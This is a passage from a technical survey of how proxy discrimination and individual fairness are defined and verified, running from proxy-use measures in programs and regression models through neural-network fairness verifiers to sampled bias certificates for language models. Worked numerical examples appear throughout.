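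For applicants outside the minority, experience minus rank has a mean of 10 − 25 = −15 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) = 11.2. To be above −5, an applicant has to exceed the mean by 10, or 0.89 standard deviations, and 18.6% do. For minority applicants the mean is −20, so they have to exceed it by 15, or 1.34 standard deviations, and 9.0% do. The top-five rule adds almost nobody, because nearly everyone from those colleges passes the other test. The ratio of the minority rate to the non-minority rate is 0.48.

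An employer could publish a correct proof of non-use for a program that hires minority applicants at less than half the rate of everyone else, even though the program would fail the four-fifths rule.

Requiring equal hiring rates among applicants who are alike in other respects doesn't fix this if those respects include the proxy. This program passes because it always gives the same answer to two applicants with the same college rank and experience. If the proxy is perfect, the requirement is also vacuously true. In a town where each postcode houses a single ethnic group, for example, a lender satisfies "equal approval rates within each postcode" whatever it does, because no postcode contains two groups to compare.

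A better property has to define what it means to use an attribute without reading it.

### Looking for the proxy inside the program

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a program as having *proxy use* of an attribute if it contains an intermediate computation whose result is associated with the attribute and influences the final output. These two conditions resemble the ones that Weerts and colleagues draw from European case law, except that here a statistical association with the attribute is enough.

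Their main example is a bank in a town with two mainly Black postcodes and two mainly white ones. If the bank's program lends only in the white postcodes, it uses a proxy for race. If it lends in one white and one Black postcode, it still uses postcodes, but its test carries no information about race.

A better-disguised program offers loans to keen applicants in white postcodes and to reluctant applicants, who will probably decline, in Black postcodes. If half the people in each group are keen, both groups get offers at the same rate, so an audit of offer rates finds no disparity. But the program contains a test for "Black postcode", and the result changes the decision.

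To make this precise, Datta and colleagues split a program into a part *p*₁, which produces an intermediate result *X*, and a remainder *p*₂, which takes *X* as an extra input. They measure the association between *X* and the protected attribute *Z* by

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*).

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and *H*(*Z*|*X*) is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains for someone who knows *X*. The association is 1 if each variable determines the other and 0 if they are independent. The influence of *p*₁ is the chance that a person's decision changes when the program swaps in the intermediate result of another randomly chosen person:

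*ι* = Pr[*p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x*)) ≠ *p*₂(*x*, *p*₁(*x′*))].

Suppose the two groups are the same size and postcode predicts race perfectly. In the devious program, the test for "Black postcode" has an association of 1. Its influence is 0.5, because half of the swaps bring in someone from the other group and every such swap reverses the decision. A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* if some computation in it has an association of at least ε and an influence above δ.

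A proxy must both predict the protected attribute and be predictable from it. With enough inputs, some combination of them will predict almost any attribute, so a test that checked only the first direction would flag most machine-learned models. The two-way test also identifies which part of an input is the proxy. For example, if only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, the proxy is that digit, not the whole postcode.

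Tschantz notes the odd consequence that a gym locker's number is not a perfect proxy for the user's sex, because sex doesn't reveal the number even though the number reveals sex. Datta and colleagues replied that the real proxy is the changing room, which a program can compute from the locker number.

### Why the definition has to read the code

This definition depends on the program's text as well as on its behaviour. Datta and colleagues show that some such dependence is unavoidable. They list four conditions that seem reasonable for any definition of use:

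1. If the attribute is an input and can change the output, the program uses it.
2. Replacing an input with a formula that always computes its value makes no difference to the verdict.
3. Adding or removing an input that the program ignores makes no difference either.
4. If all the inputs are independent of the attribute, the program doesn't use it.

They prove that no definition based purely on input-output behaviour can satisfy all four conditions. For example, suppose that postcode determines race in a town, and that a program reads both and approves an applicant only if the race on file differs from the one the postcode implies. Changing the race on file changes the answer, so the program uses race by condition 1. If the program instead computes race from the postcode, it still uses race by condition 2. But the two then always match, so the program declines everybody and behaves like a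 program with no inputs. By conditions 3 and 4, it therefore doesn't use race.

Reading the code avoids this problem, because the rewritten program still contains a line that computes race. But two programs with identical behaviour can get different verdicts, as the companion paper *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) acknowledges. An engineer who wants to hide a proxy can therefore try to rewrite the program until no single expression reveals it, and the definition is not claimed to prevent this. The definition can also miss a proxy made up of many scattered expressions, each with little influence. Applying it requires access to the code, which an outside auditor may not have.

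The search works well on programs that were not written to evade it. It tries every subexpression, so on a given dataset it finds every case the definition covers. When it finds an unacceptable one, a repair procedure replaces a nearby expression with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

Datta and colleagues deleted the sex column from the 1994 census data described in the previous section, then trained a decision tree to predict high incomes. The tree first tested the column that contains "husband" and "wife". The repair kept that test but replaced a later test of education with a constant, which greatly reduced the first test's influence.

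They also analysed the promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, using data on 118 firefighters. The whole rule's association with race was 0.044. The branches for lieutenants and captains had higher associations, 0.051 and 0.060, because those who qualified were overwhelmingly white. An auditor using a threshold of 0.05 would clear the whole rule but flag both branches.

### The threshold decides the verdict

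Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the definition to models whose prediction is a weighted sum, *Ŷ* = *β*₁*X*₁ + … + *β*ₙ*X*ₙ. A sum has no natural intermediate steps, since one can add the terms in any order. They therefore count any *component* of the form

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*X*ₙ, with each *α* between 0 and 1,

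as an intermediate result. Its association is the square of its correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the prediction.

Finding the most influential component with an association of at least ε is then an optimization problem. Solving an approximate version takes under a second. The approximation overstates influence, so it sometimes raises a false alarm but never misses a proxy. If it finds no such component with influence above δ, this certifies that the model has no (ε, δ)-proxy use in the population that the data describe.

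Yeom and colleagues tried this on a model that Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, which explained about 80% of the variation in the scores, and analysed data on 290,085 people. If an auditor sets δ at 0.05, the imitation fails when ε is 0.03, because it contains a proxy for race with an influence of 0.11. With the same δ, it passes when ε is 0.05, because the approximate search proves that no proxy has an influence above 0.027.

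Their advice is to set neither threshold much above 0.05, since an association of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, which isn't trivial. The hiring program shows how much can get past that threshold. Its score, experience minus rank, is a weighted sum, so the same measures apply. The correlation between minority status and college rank is the difference in means times the standard deviation of minority status, divided by the standard deviation of rank:

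5 × 0.365 / 10.2 ≈ 0.18.

The association is the square of this, about 0.03. College rank has an influence of 0.81 on the score, far above any plausible δ. So the score has proxy use if ε is 0.03 but not if ε is 0.05. In either case, the program hires minority applicants at 48% of the rate at which it hires others.

The final decision looks even less like a proxy. Its squared correlation with minority status is about 0.009, and its association on the entropy measure is about 0.006. Both numbers are small because the program rejects 83% of applicants and the minority is only 16% of the population, so knowing a person's ethnicity helps little in predicting whether they got the job. A threshold low enough to flag this program would also flag many features that correlate weakly with ethnicity.

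In other cases, any sensible threshold gives the same result. Yeom and colleagues trained a second model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. One component, built from 58 of the inputs, had an association of 0.85 with a community's racial make-up and an influence of 0.34. The strongest association for any single input was 0.73, so checking inputs one at a time would have understated the problem.

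Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, suggests that courts could at first work without a fixed threshold, comparing the available decision tools and preferring the one with the weakest total proxy power. Lawmakers could set caps later, once courts and developers had learned more about how much power particular variables have. Fagan concedes that the comparison is harder when two tools produce similar but not identical results.

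### Who decides which proxies are acceptable

A lender that ignored everything correlated with sex or race would have very little information left to use. Datta and colleagues trained a model on 125 Japanese credit applications, again without sex as an input, and the model first checked whether the applicant had a job. Employment status was more closely associated with sex (0.020) than the model's output was (0.005). Neither association nor influence captures the fact that a lender has an obvious reason to ask about employment but no comparable reason to ask who is a husband.

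For this reason their definition of *proxy discrimination*, unlike their definition of proxy use, includes a *normative judgment oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is a component that supplies answers without anyone specifying how. Here it would in practice be a person or a committee with knowledge of law and ethics. The program exhibits proxy discrimination if the search finds a proxy use and the oracle rejects it.

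The search points to a particular expression, so the experts who serve as the oracle can discuss whether a bank may ask about jobs instead of whether the model is fair in general. But they review only what the search finds, so they can dismiss a false alarm but can't catch a proxy that the search missed because the data were unrepresentative or the threshold was too high.

Yeom and colleagues build a limited version of this judgement into the property by letting the user declare one input *exempt*. The model then fails only if a proxy remains without that input, or if other inputs combine with it into a noticeably stronger proxy. In the Chicago model they exempted gang membership, a plausible cause of involvement in shootings, and every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033. In the crime model, exempting one input changed little, because other inputs carried nearly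 the same information. Someone still has to defend the exemption against possible objections, such as that police officers decide whom to record as a gang member.

### Adding causes

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) expresses the same judgement as labels on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It starts with the case of Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. Whether this clears the university of discrimination depends on whether one considers it acceptable for sex to affect admission through choice of department.

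Department is a *resolving variable* if people accept the protected attribute's effect on it as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if some causal path leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

That definition treats every path as suspect until someone excuses it. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer the opposite presumption, under which all paths are acceptable except those through variables that someone has labelled as proxies. A decision *R* is then free of proxy discrimination if

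Pr(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) = Pr(*R* | do(*P* = *p′*)) for all values *p* and *p′* of the proxy *P*.

The "do" means setting the proxy's value by intervening, as in an experiment, instead of selecting people who already have that value.

In the hiring program, minority status affects college rank, which affects hiring. Whether the program counts as discriminatory depends on how college rank is labeled, even when the code and population stay the same. There is no unresolved discrimination if college rank is a resolving variable. If it is a proxy, the program discriminates, because setting everyone's college rank to 10 would get 84% of applicants hired and setting it to 20 would get 16% hired.

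The causal version also shows why deleting a proxy may not be enough. Suppose private schooling is the proxy, and each year of it adds 3 points to an applicant's test score. A model whose only input is the score still rewards private schooling. To satisfy the property, the model also needs the number of years as an input so that it can subtract 3 points for each, and a ban on using the proxy would prevent this correction.

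The main difficulty is getting the right causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot in general reveal whether a model shows unresolved discrimination. They construct two causal scenarios that produce exactly the same statistics. In one, the attribute influences the most accurate predictor only through the resolving variable, and in the other it also does so by another path. Even with the software and a perfect dataset, a verifier can't determine which scenario is true. Someone therefore has to supply the graph and justify it, and a proof based on a wrong graph may not hold in the real world. Their paper reports no experiments.

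### What a regulator could check

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, ask what a regulator would need to certify a bank's lending software. In their scheme, the bank lists every input, explains how it computes each one and lets the regulator run the software, but keeps the rest secret. The regulator decides which attributes are sensitive and which variables are *allowed*. Salary might be allowed even though it correlates with sex, if the bank can show a business need similar to the one US disparate impact law requires.

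There are two main checks. The regulator tests whether the inputs that are not allowed reveal a sensitive attribute. For each sufficiently large group of applicants who share some values *y* of those inputs, she compares the frequency of the attribute in the group with its frequency overall, and requires

|Pr(*X* = *x*) − Pr(*X* = *x* | *Y* = *y*)| / sd(*X*) < ε.

She repeats the comparison among applicants who have the same values for the allowed inputs, because two inputs that are harmless separately can together reveal a protected attribute. For example, owning a pet may be equally common among men and women but go with a high salary only among men. Pet ownership then reveals nothing about sex by itself, but it does when combined with salary.

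The regulator also checks that changing a sensitive attribute never changes the decision when the allowed variables stay fixed. For software that takes no sensitive inputs, this property is the same as non-use and is vacuously true. The regulator must therefore rely mostly on the check for proxies.

The result for the hiring program depends on which group of applicants is checked. Among applicants from colleges ranked below 40th, 31% belong to the minority, against 16% overall, a gap of 0.41 standard deviations. Among those from colleges ranked 20th to 30th, the gap is only 0.04. With ε at 0.1, the first group's gap is large enough for the program to fail, although the correlation-based test cleared it at its recommended threshold of 0.05. If the regulator puts college rank on the allowed list, the program passes, because experience carries no information about ethnicity. Chockler and Halpern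 discuss a nearly identical example, in which a state government prefers graduates of prestigious universities, and say only that allowing this preference would require a strong business case.

The bank has to explain how it computes its inputs because a formula can't detect whether an input hides a protected attribute. Suppose the regulator allows salary as an input and lets the bank convert salaries into its own units. During the conversion, the bank sets the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The software can now base every decision on sex through an input that the regulator has approved.

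The second check can also make the opposite error and count a bank that lends to everyone as unfair. Chockler and Halpern describe a model in which women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. If the regulator allows the bank to use salary, she has to hold a woman's salary at "low" while changing the woman's sex. Impulsivity then becomes "high", and the bank would decline this imaginary man.

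Proving that software passes the second check for every possible applicant is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. A system with 1,000 yes/no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants. Chockler and Halpern reply that the regulator cares only about real applicants and can check each of them quickly. That is reasonable, but the certificate is then a test result that doesn't cover next year's applicants.

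### Proxies as logical consequences

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) defines proxy discrimination without using probabilities. It starts from an *abductive explanation* of a decision, a minimal set of facts about a person that guarantees the outcome, and adds *background knowledge*, a list of constraints that all real people satisfy. An explanation is a factor of proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention the protected attribute but, given the background knowledge, applies only to people with the same value of that attribute.

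Their example uses a German credit dataset, in which no woman is both single and seeking a car loan. A man called Yahya gets a good credit rating, and the explanation includes the facts that he is single and wants a car loan. The explanation doesn't mention sex, but in this dataset it can be true only of men, so they conclude that his rating is biased.

They also prove that whenever the background knowledge makes some variable a proxy, it is possible to build two decision systems that make the same decision about every real person, even though one satisfies the non-use property and the other violates it. The violation involves only people whom the background knowledge rules out, such as a single woman who wants a car loan.

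The example is not entirely convincing. A gap in a dataset is weak evidence that single women never borrow to buy cars, and one who did would remove the proxy. If the explanation guarantees a good rating to everyone who fits it, she would get one too, so it is hard to see how Yahya benefited from being a man. The definition also misses statistical proxies because it requires certainty. In the hiring program, every college rank occurs in both groups, so no combination of rank and experience determines anyone's ethnicity, and the program passes.

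### Proxy discrimination as a cluster of concerns

The hiring program passes some of these tests and fails others, and several of the verdicts change with a threshold or a label. Tschantz compared the definitions in the literature and concluded that they disagree because people worry about several different things. He breaks the idea into seven elements:

- *Capacity*: the proxy carries information about the attribute.
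- *Proxy use*: the proxy affects the decision.
- *Target unused*: the decision doesn't use the attribute itself.
- *Bottom-line impact*: decisions end up associated with the attribute.
- *Consequential use*: using the proxy is what produces that association.
- *Capacity-induced use*: the model uses the proxy because it carries information about the attribute.
- *Substitution*: the model uses the proxy because it can't use the attribute.

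The hiring program has the first only weakly, but it clearly has the second, third and fourth. It also has the fifth, since giving every applicant the same college rank would make the two hiring rates equal. Whether it has the last two depends on why it relies on college rank, which can't be determined from the code or the population model. To find out, an auditor would have to retrain the model on altered data, and Tschantz notes that there is no standard way to alter the data.

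None of the elements is enough on its own. A genetic test for the sickle cell trait is associated with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is hardly using a proxy for race. Capacity also varies with the population. A feature might be strongly correlated with race in the United States as a whole, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If a company sells its software everywhere but has most of its customers in Atlanta, it isn't obvious which correlation should count.

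Tschantz finds no combination of the elements that is clearly both necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and no natural cut-off for how strong each element must be. A precise definition will therefore either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. He still considers "proxy discrimination" a useful name for a cluster of related concerns, but not for sorting models into permitted and prohibited ones. An engineer can prove a narrower property, such as that no component of a model has both an association with race above 0.03 and an influence above 0.05, but in Tschantz's view that property should have a different name.

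## Stating that similar people are treated alike, and proving it for neural networks

The non-use property compares two applicants who are identical except for the protected attribute, but people who complain of unfair treatment usually compare themselves with someone who is only similar. Suppose a lender refuses a woman who earns 41,000 and approves a man who earns 40,500. She has an obvious complaint, but the pair is not a counterexample to non-use because their incomes differ.

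Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed the standard formal property for such cases in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) and called it *individual fairness*. It requires that outcomes differ no more than people do:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x′*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x′*) for all *x* and *x′*.

Here *M*(*x*) stands for applicant *x*'s chances of each outcome, *D* measures how far apart two sets of chances are, and *d* measures how different the two applicants are in ways relevant to the decision. If *d* is 0.02 for the two applicants above, their chances of approval may differ by at most two percentage points.

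The formula's ethical content is in the function *d*, the *similarity measure*. An employer can satisfy the formula while turning away mothers who took time off if *d* counts a two-year career break as a large difference between job applicants, but not if *d* ignores career breaks. A measure that puts every two people at distance 1 permits any decisions. Dwork and colleagues take *d* as given and suggest that it should ideally reflect society's best agreement about who is alike for the task. Two people who disagree about whether college rank should matter in hiring will also disagree about *d*, and a proof that uses one person's *d* gives the other no reason to accept the result.

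### From a distance to a box

Verifiers use a cruder measure, under which two people are either similar or not. Khedr and Shoukry (2023), in *CertiFair*, set a tolerance *δᵢ* for each feature and count two people as similar if

|*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*| ≤ *δᵢ* for every feature *i*.

Similar people must then get the same answer. Everyone similar to a given applicant lies in a box around that applicant, with sides set by the tolerances. If the protected attribute may take any value and every other tolerance is zero, this requirement is the same as the non-use property. Most of the tools below prove only that special case, although their inventors call it individual fairness.

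A wider box causes a problem that Dwork's condition avoids. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, give the example of treating two people as similar if their ages differ by no more than five years. A 30-year-old must then get the same answer as a 35-year-old, who must get the same answer as a 40-year-old, and so on up to 80. So if the rule holds for all applicants, age can't affect the decision. Any cut-off separates some nearly identical people. Under Dwork's condition, the chance of approval can rise gradually with income, though a lender would then have to choose at random among applicants near the cut-off.

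Some tools avoid the problem by checking the property *locally*, in the boxes around particular people, so that only people close to the cut-off fail. But a local result covers only those boxes. Khedr and Shoukry trained a network, and the verifier found no violation near anyone in the training data. When they checked the property *globally*, over all possible pairs, they could certify only 66% of the regions they had divided the input space into.

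### A proof for a network with one neuron

A neural network is made up of *neurons*. Each computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and passes the result through a simple function, most often ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which replaces negative numbers with zero. A lender's network with a single neuron might compute

score = ReLU(*x* − 0.4) + 0.1*a*,

where *x* summarizes the applicant's finances on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* is 1 for men and 0 for women. The lender approves anyone who scores 0.3 or more.

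To check that the network does not use *a*, a verifier uses the workaround described in the first section and pairs two copies of the network. Both receive the same *x*, but one receives *a* = 0 and the other *a* = 1.

The verifier next bounds the scores by *interval arithmetic*, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − 0.4 lies between −0.4 and 0.6, and the ReLU turns this into 0 to 0.6. Women's scores therefore lie between 0 and 0.6 and men's between 0.1 and 0.7. Both ranges contain the cut-off, so nothing follows yet. The verifier splits the range of *x* in half and tries again:

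| Range of *x* | Women's scores | Men's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Same answer: decline |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.7 | Undecided, so split |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.35 to 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.7 | Same answer: approve |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.1 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.45 | Undecided, so split |

After two splits, 75% of the range is settled. Two more splits produce the piece from 0.625 to 0.6875, where all women score below 0.3 and all men score above it, so every pair in that piece is a violation.

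Splitting can also let the verifier *prune* the network. When *x* is between 0 and 0.25, *x* − 0.4 is always negative, so the neuron outputs 0. The verifier can delete the neuron for that piece without changing the network's output.

For an exact result, the verifier passes the remaining question to a *constraint solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. Here it must find an *x* with ReLU(*x* − 0.4) < 0.3 and ReLU(*x* − 0.4) + 0.1 ≥ 0.3. If the neuron is off, the second condition becomes 0.1 ≥ 0.3, which is false. If it is on, the conditions reduce to 0.6 ≤ *x* < 0.7. The solver might return *x* = 0.65, where a woman scores 0.25 and a man 0.35. Pruning matters because a network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of on and off.

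So applicants with *x* from 0.6 up to 0.7 would get a different answer if their sex were different, and the verifier can certify everyone else. The certified region covers 90% of the input space, but it may not contain 90% of the applicants. If 40% of this lender's applicants have finances in the uncertified range, the certificate covers only the other 60%.

In larger networks, interval arithmetic often produces ranges that are too wide because it treats neurons as independent. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two neurons that compute ReLU(*x*₁ + 6*x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁ − 6*x*₂), where *x*₁ runs from 0 to 8 and *x*₂ from −1 to 1. Each can reach 14, but the first does so only when *x*₂ is 1 and the second only when *x*₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic allows both to reach 14 at once, so it computes a minimum of −1.8 for the network's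 output, while the true minimum is −0.6. The bounds are still sound, but a verifier that relies on them will leave some true properties undecided.

### What the verifiers found

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or whether a bank's customer will accept an offer. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a website where data scientists share models, and the rest from earlier research. They first ran a solver on the paired networks without simplifying them, and after 30 hours it had reached an answer for only one of the 25.

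The tool, Fairify, divides the input space into between 201 and 16,000 pieces, depending on the dataset, then prunes the network separately for each piece and calls the solver. With 30 minutes per network, it found violations in 19 of the 25 networks and left the other six undecided. With an hour per network and smaller pieces, it found violations in three of those six. It didn't certify any of the 25 networks as a whole, though for one credit network it proved the property on 199 of 201 pieces.

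If the solver runs out of time on a piece, Fairify also removes neurons that stayed inactive in 1,000 simulated runs. This can change the network's answers for some applicants, so the proof is about the pruned network. Biswas and Rajan suggest that developers deploy the pruned version so that the proof applies to the software in use.

A counterexample from a verification tool such as Fairify need not resemble a real applicant. One violation Fairify found involves two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week.

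*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) is designed to measure how widespread the violations are. It uses interval arithmetic to bound both groups' scores and keeps splitting the input space, as in the table above, without calling a solver. It then adds up the share of the input space where both groups provably get the same answer. It found violations in all 32 networks tested, including Fairify's 25, usually within a minute.

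The share of the input space that FairQuant certified varied widely. It certified 19% for one income network, where it found 71,012 violations, and 99.8% for one credit network, where it found nine. But the credit network is correct 69% of the time, and 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would be about as accurate. A network that gives almost everyone the same answer satisfies almost any rule about equal treatment. For this reason, Khedr and Shoukry report how often their networks make a positive decision.

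FairQuant's percentages assume that applicants are spread evenly over the input space, although Kim and colleagues say that the method could use a realistic distribution instead. The tool certifies a piece of that space only if everyone in it gets the same answer, so with continuous inputs it can't certify a piece that straddles the cut-off, even for a network that ignores sex. Further splitting shrinks this undecided region but doesn't remove it.

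PyFair, the tool that Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) present in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, also pairs two copies of the network. It runs the pair on one input, records which neurons were on, and uses a solver to find an input that produces a different pattern. If it exhausts all the patterns without finding a violation, it has proved that none exists. PyFair found violations in 15 of 17 networks when several protected attributes could change at once.

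To see how often that happens, Huang and colleagues built five networks that were fair by construction, with every weight on the protected attribute set to zero. PyFair verified two of them, with 9 and 10 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output), and ran out of time on the other three, which had between 50 and 124. The two-line proof of non-use from the previous section would have worked immediately for these networks. A general-purpose search can therefore fail to prove a property that is obvious from the network's structure.

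All these tools are of limited use to a developer who only wants to keep a model from using an attribute, because the developer can delete that column and the property then holds automatically. The tools are more useful when there is a reason to keep the attribute, as when a lender may lawfully consider age, or when the similarity measure lets similar people differ in other features too.

### Training and repairing networks

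Since ordinary training rarely produces a network that passes, several groups have tried to build the property in. Khedr and Shoukry compute an upper bound on how far the scores of any two similar people can differ, and add a penalty for it during training. They divide the input space by categorical features such as occupation and marital status, and report the share of regions in which the verifier proves that there is no violation. For the non-use property, the results were:

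| Dataset | Certified regions, ordinary training | Certified regions, with penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.8% | 97.9% | −2.2 |
| German credit | 14.8% | 92.6% | −2.6 |
| Reoffending | 47.2% | 100% | −3.2 |
| Law school | 34.2% | 70.1% | −2.7 |

These are large gains for a modest loss of accuracy. The percentages weight every region equally, so a combination of categories that describes nobody counts as much as one that describes thousands of people.

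With a tolerance on numerical features as well, the income network reached 100%. If the tolerance covers all numerical features and they vary continuously, the argument about ages above implies that such a network gives the same answer to everyone with the same categorical features, whatever their age or working hours. Its accuracy was still 82.3%, which suggests that the categorical features alone predict income fairly well on this dataset, though a lender might still want to use the numerical ones.

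In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) aim to make verification after training unnecessary. They start from a network that a verifier has proved fair. Such a network is easy to find because an untrained network can give everyone the same answer. They then train it with *randomised response*, which sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a random value. They argue that, with the right amount of randomness, the updates that would make the network depend on the attribute cancel out.

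By their main theorem, the updated network is "expected to be individually fair", meaning that the cancellation holds on average over the random draws. The proof also relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small updates. Non-use fails if a single applicant's answer depends on the attribute, so an average over possible training runs can't establish it for the network that one run produces. A developer who needs a certificate should still run a verifier on the finished network.

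ProF, the repair method that Ma and colleagues propose, starts with a trained network and a list of people, 100 in their experiments. It first adjusts the network to narrow the range of internal values that each person's box can produce. It then solves an optimization problem to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts each person's whole box on one side of the cut-off. If the solver finds one, the repaired network provably treats each person on the list the same as everyone similar to them.

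The proof covers 100 people, and the evidence for everyone else comes from testing. Before repair, an average of 10.6% of the people in the datasets would have got a different answer if their protected attribute had been different. The repair reduced this to 0.4% and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. A company that advertises such a repair as "provably fair" should state how many people the proof covers.

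### Debiased networks with lower scores

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) also works person by person. It draws 100 people from a dataset and computes the exact set of outputs the network can produce for each person's box. The *verified fairness score* is the share of these people for whom the network's answer stays the same throughout the box.

When only the attribute changed, the score was between 74% and 89% for nine networks. The paper calls this case counterfactual fairness, using the term more narrowly than a later section does. Running each network twice per person would have given the same numbers, so here the score is an ordinary test result. The sample is also small, so a result of 89 out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 81% to 94%.

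The proof adds something when other features may vary too, because a box then contains infinitely many people. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 update of the underlying verifier, reports results for two income networks. With only the attribute changed, the scores were 89% and 87%. They fell to 69% and 71% with a tolerance of 0.05 on the other features, and to 22% and 27% with a tolerance of 0.10. Much of this fall is probably unrelated to sex or race, because a larger box is more likely to reach the cut-off, and anyone whose box reaches it fails, even if the network ignores the protected attribute.

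*FairNNV* tested *adversarial debiasing*, a popular way to reduce bias during training. A second network tries to guess each person's sex from the first network's predictions, and training penalizes the first network when the guesses are good. On three income networks, the method improved all three usual group statistics, including the ratio of selection rates, but surprisingly, the debiased networks generally had lower verified scores than the originals.

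Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing may correct a network on its training data but leave problems in sparsely populated parts of the input space. Another possible explanation is that the debiased network makes its predictions less informative about sex by giving women extra points to offset their lower recorded incomes. This would narrow the gap between the groups but make the answer depend on sex, like the lower pass mark for women in the discussion of discrimination law. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a developer can't infer similar treatment of individuals from better group statistics, or treat debiasing as a step towards a non-use certificate.

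### How large the verified networks are

The networks in these studies are small. The two income networks in the NNV3 evaluation have 24 and 50 hidden neurons, and none of Fairify's 25 networks has more than about 300. The largest network that FairQuant handled has 10,000 hidden neurons in ten layers, and the analysis took 101 seconds, but that network has only six inputs. Splitting the input space works well with six inputs because a few dozen pieces can cover it. On a network with 13 inputs and only 128 hidden neurons, FairQuant left 81% of the input space undecided.

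Many lenders use scorecards or decision trees with a few dozen inputs, and a useful certificate is realistic for software of that size. Language models are far too large to certify this way. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, while the smaller of the two income networks has a few hundred. Tumlin and colleagues also note that NNV3 can't yet handle attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, or models that generate text piece by piece, using their earlier output as input.

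### Language models

Suppose an employer asks a language model to assess CVs. No input field contains the applicant's sex, so a verifier has no field to change. The text may still reveal it through a first name, a pronoun in a reference, membership of a women's chess club or a gap in employment. The formula *f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a′*) requires changing *a* while keeping *x* fixed, but there is no unique way to do this to a text. If an auditor changes "Emily" to "James" and leaves the women's chess club, the CV becomes odd, but deleting the club removes an achievement. A name can also suggest age, class or ethnicity, so changing it may alter more than the applicant's apparent sex.

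Someone therefore has to write the pairs of texts that count as equivalent, which amounts to choosing a similarity measure. Someone also has to decide which differences in the output count as bias, because two assessments of a CV will rarely match word for word, even if the model receives the same CV twice.

For these reasons, certificates for language models are statistical. The best-known method comes from *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It takes a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and puts a random prefix in front of them. The prefixes may be random strings of tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around a model's safety training), or slightly altered jailbreaks. The method samples many prefixes, checks the model's responses for bias, and computes high-confidence bounds on the probability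 of an unbiased response.

The mathematics is that of an opinion poll. Let *p* be the probability that a randomly drawn set of prompts produces a biased result. The chance of seeing no biased result in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If an auditor sees none, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, every *p* for which this chance is below 5%, which leaves

*p* ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

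With 50 clean draws the bound is 5.8%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. If 5 of 50 draws are biased, the standard 95% interval for *p* runs from about 3% to 22%. These calculations don't depend on the model's size, and an auditor who supplies her own prompts doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Tumlin and colleagues added a related mode to NNV3 for networks too large to analyse exactly, and tested it on a network that detects objects in images. They needed 9,230 samples for each property to be 99.9% confident that the computed range contains the network's output at least 99.9% of the time. The range may still miss the outputs for some inputs.

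A sampled certificate covers only the distribution from which the auditor drew the prompts. If she used short sentences about occupations with random prefixes, the result is weak evidence about ten-page CVs. Even with a failure rate of 0.3%, an employer that screens 200,000 CVs would treat 600 of them in a biased way. The certified probability also doesn't apply to an applicant or attacker who searches for a bad prompt, because they aren't drawing at random.

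Errors in judging the responses, whether by a person or a program, also carry over into the bounds. If an automatic judge detects only insults, a model that describes men as "decisive" and women as "supportive" could get an excellent certificate. Drawing more samples would tighten the bound but not correct the error. An auditor can estimate such errors by having people review some of the responses, but the reviewers also need a standard for deciding when two different assessments are equally fair.

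## Stating that groups are selected at equal rates

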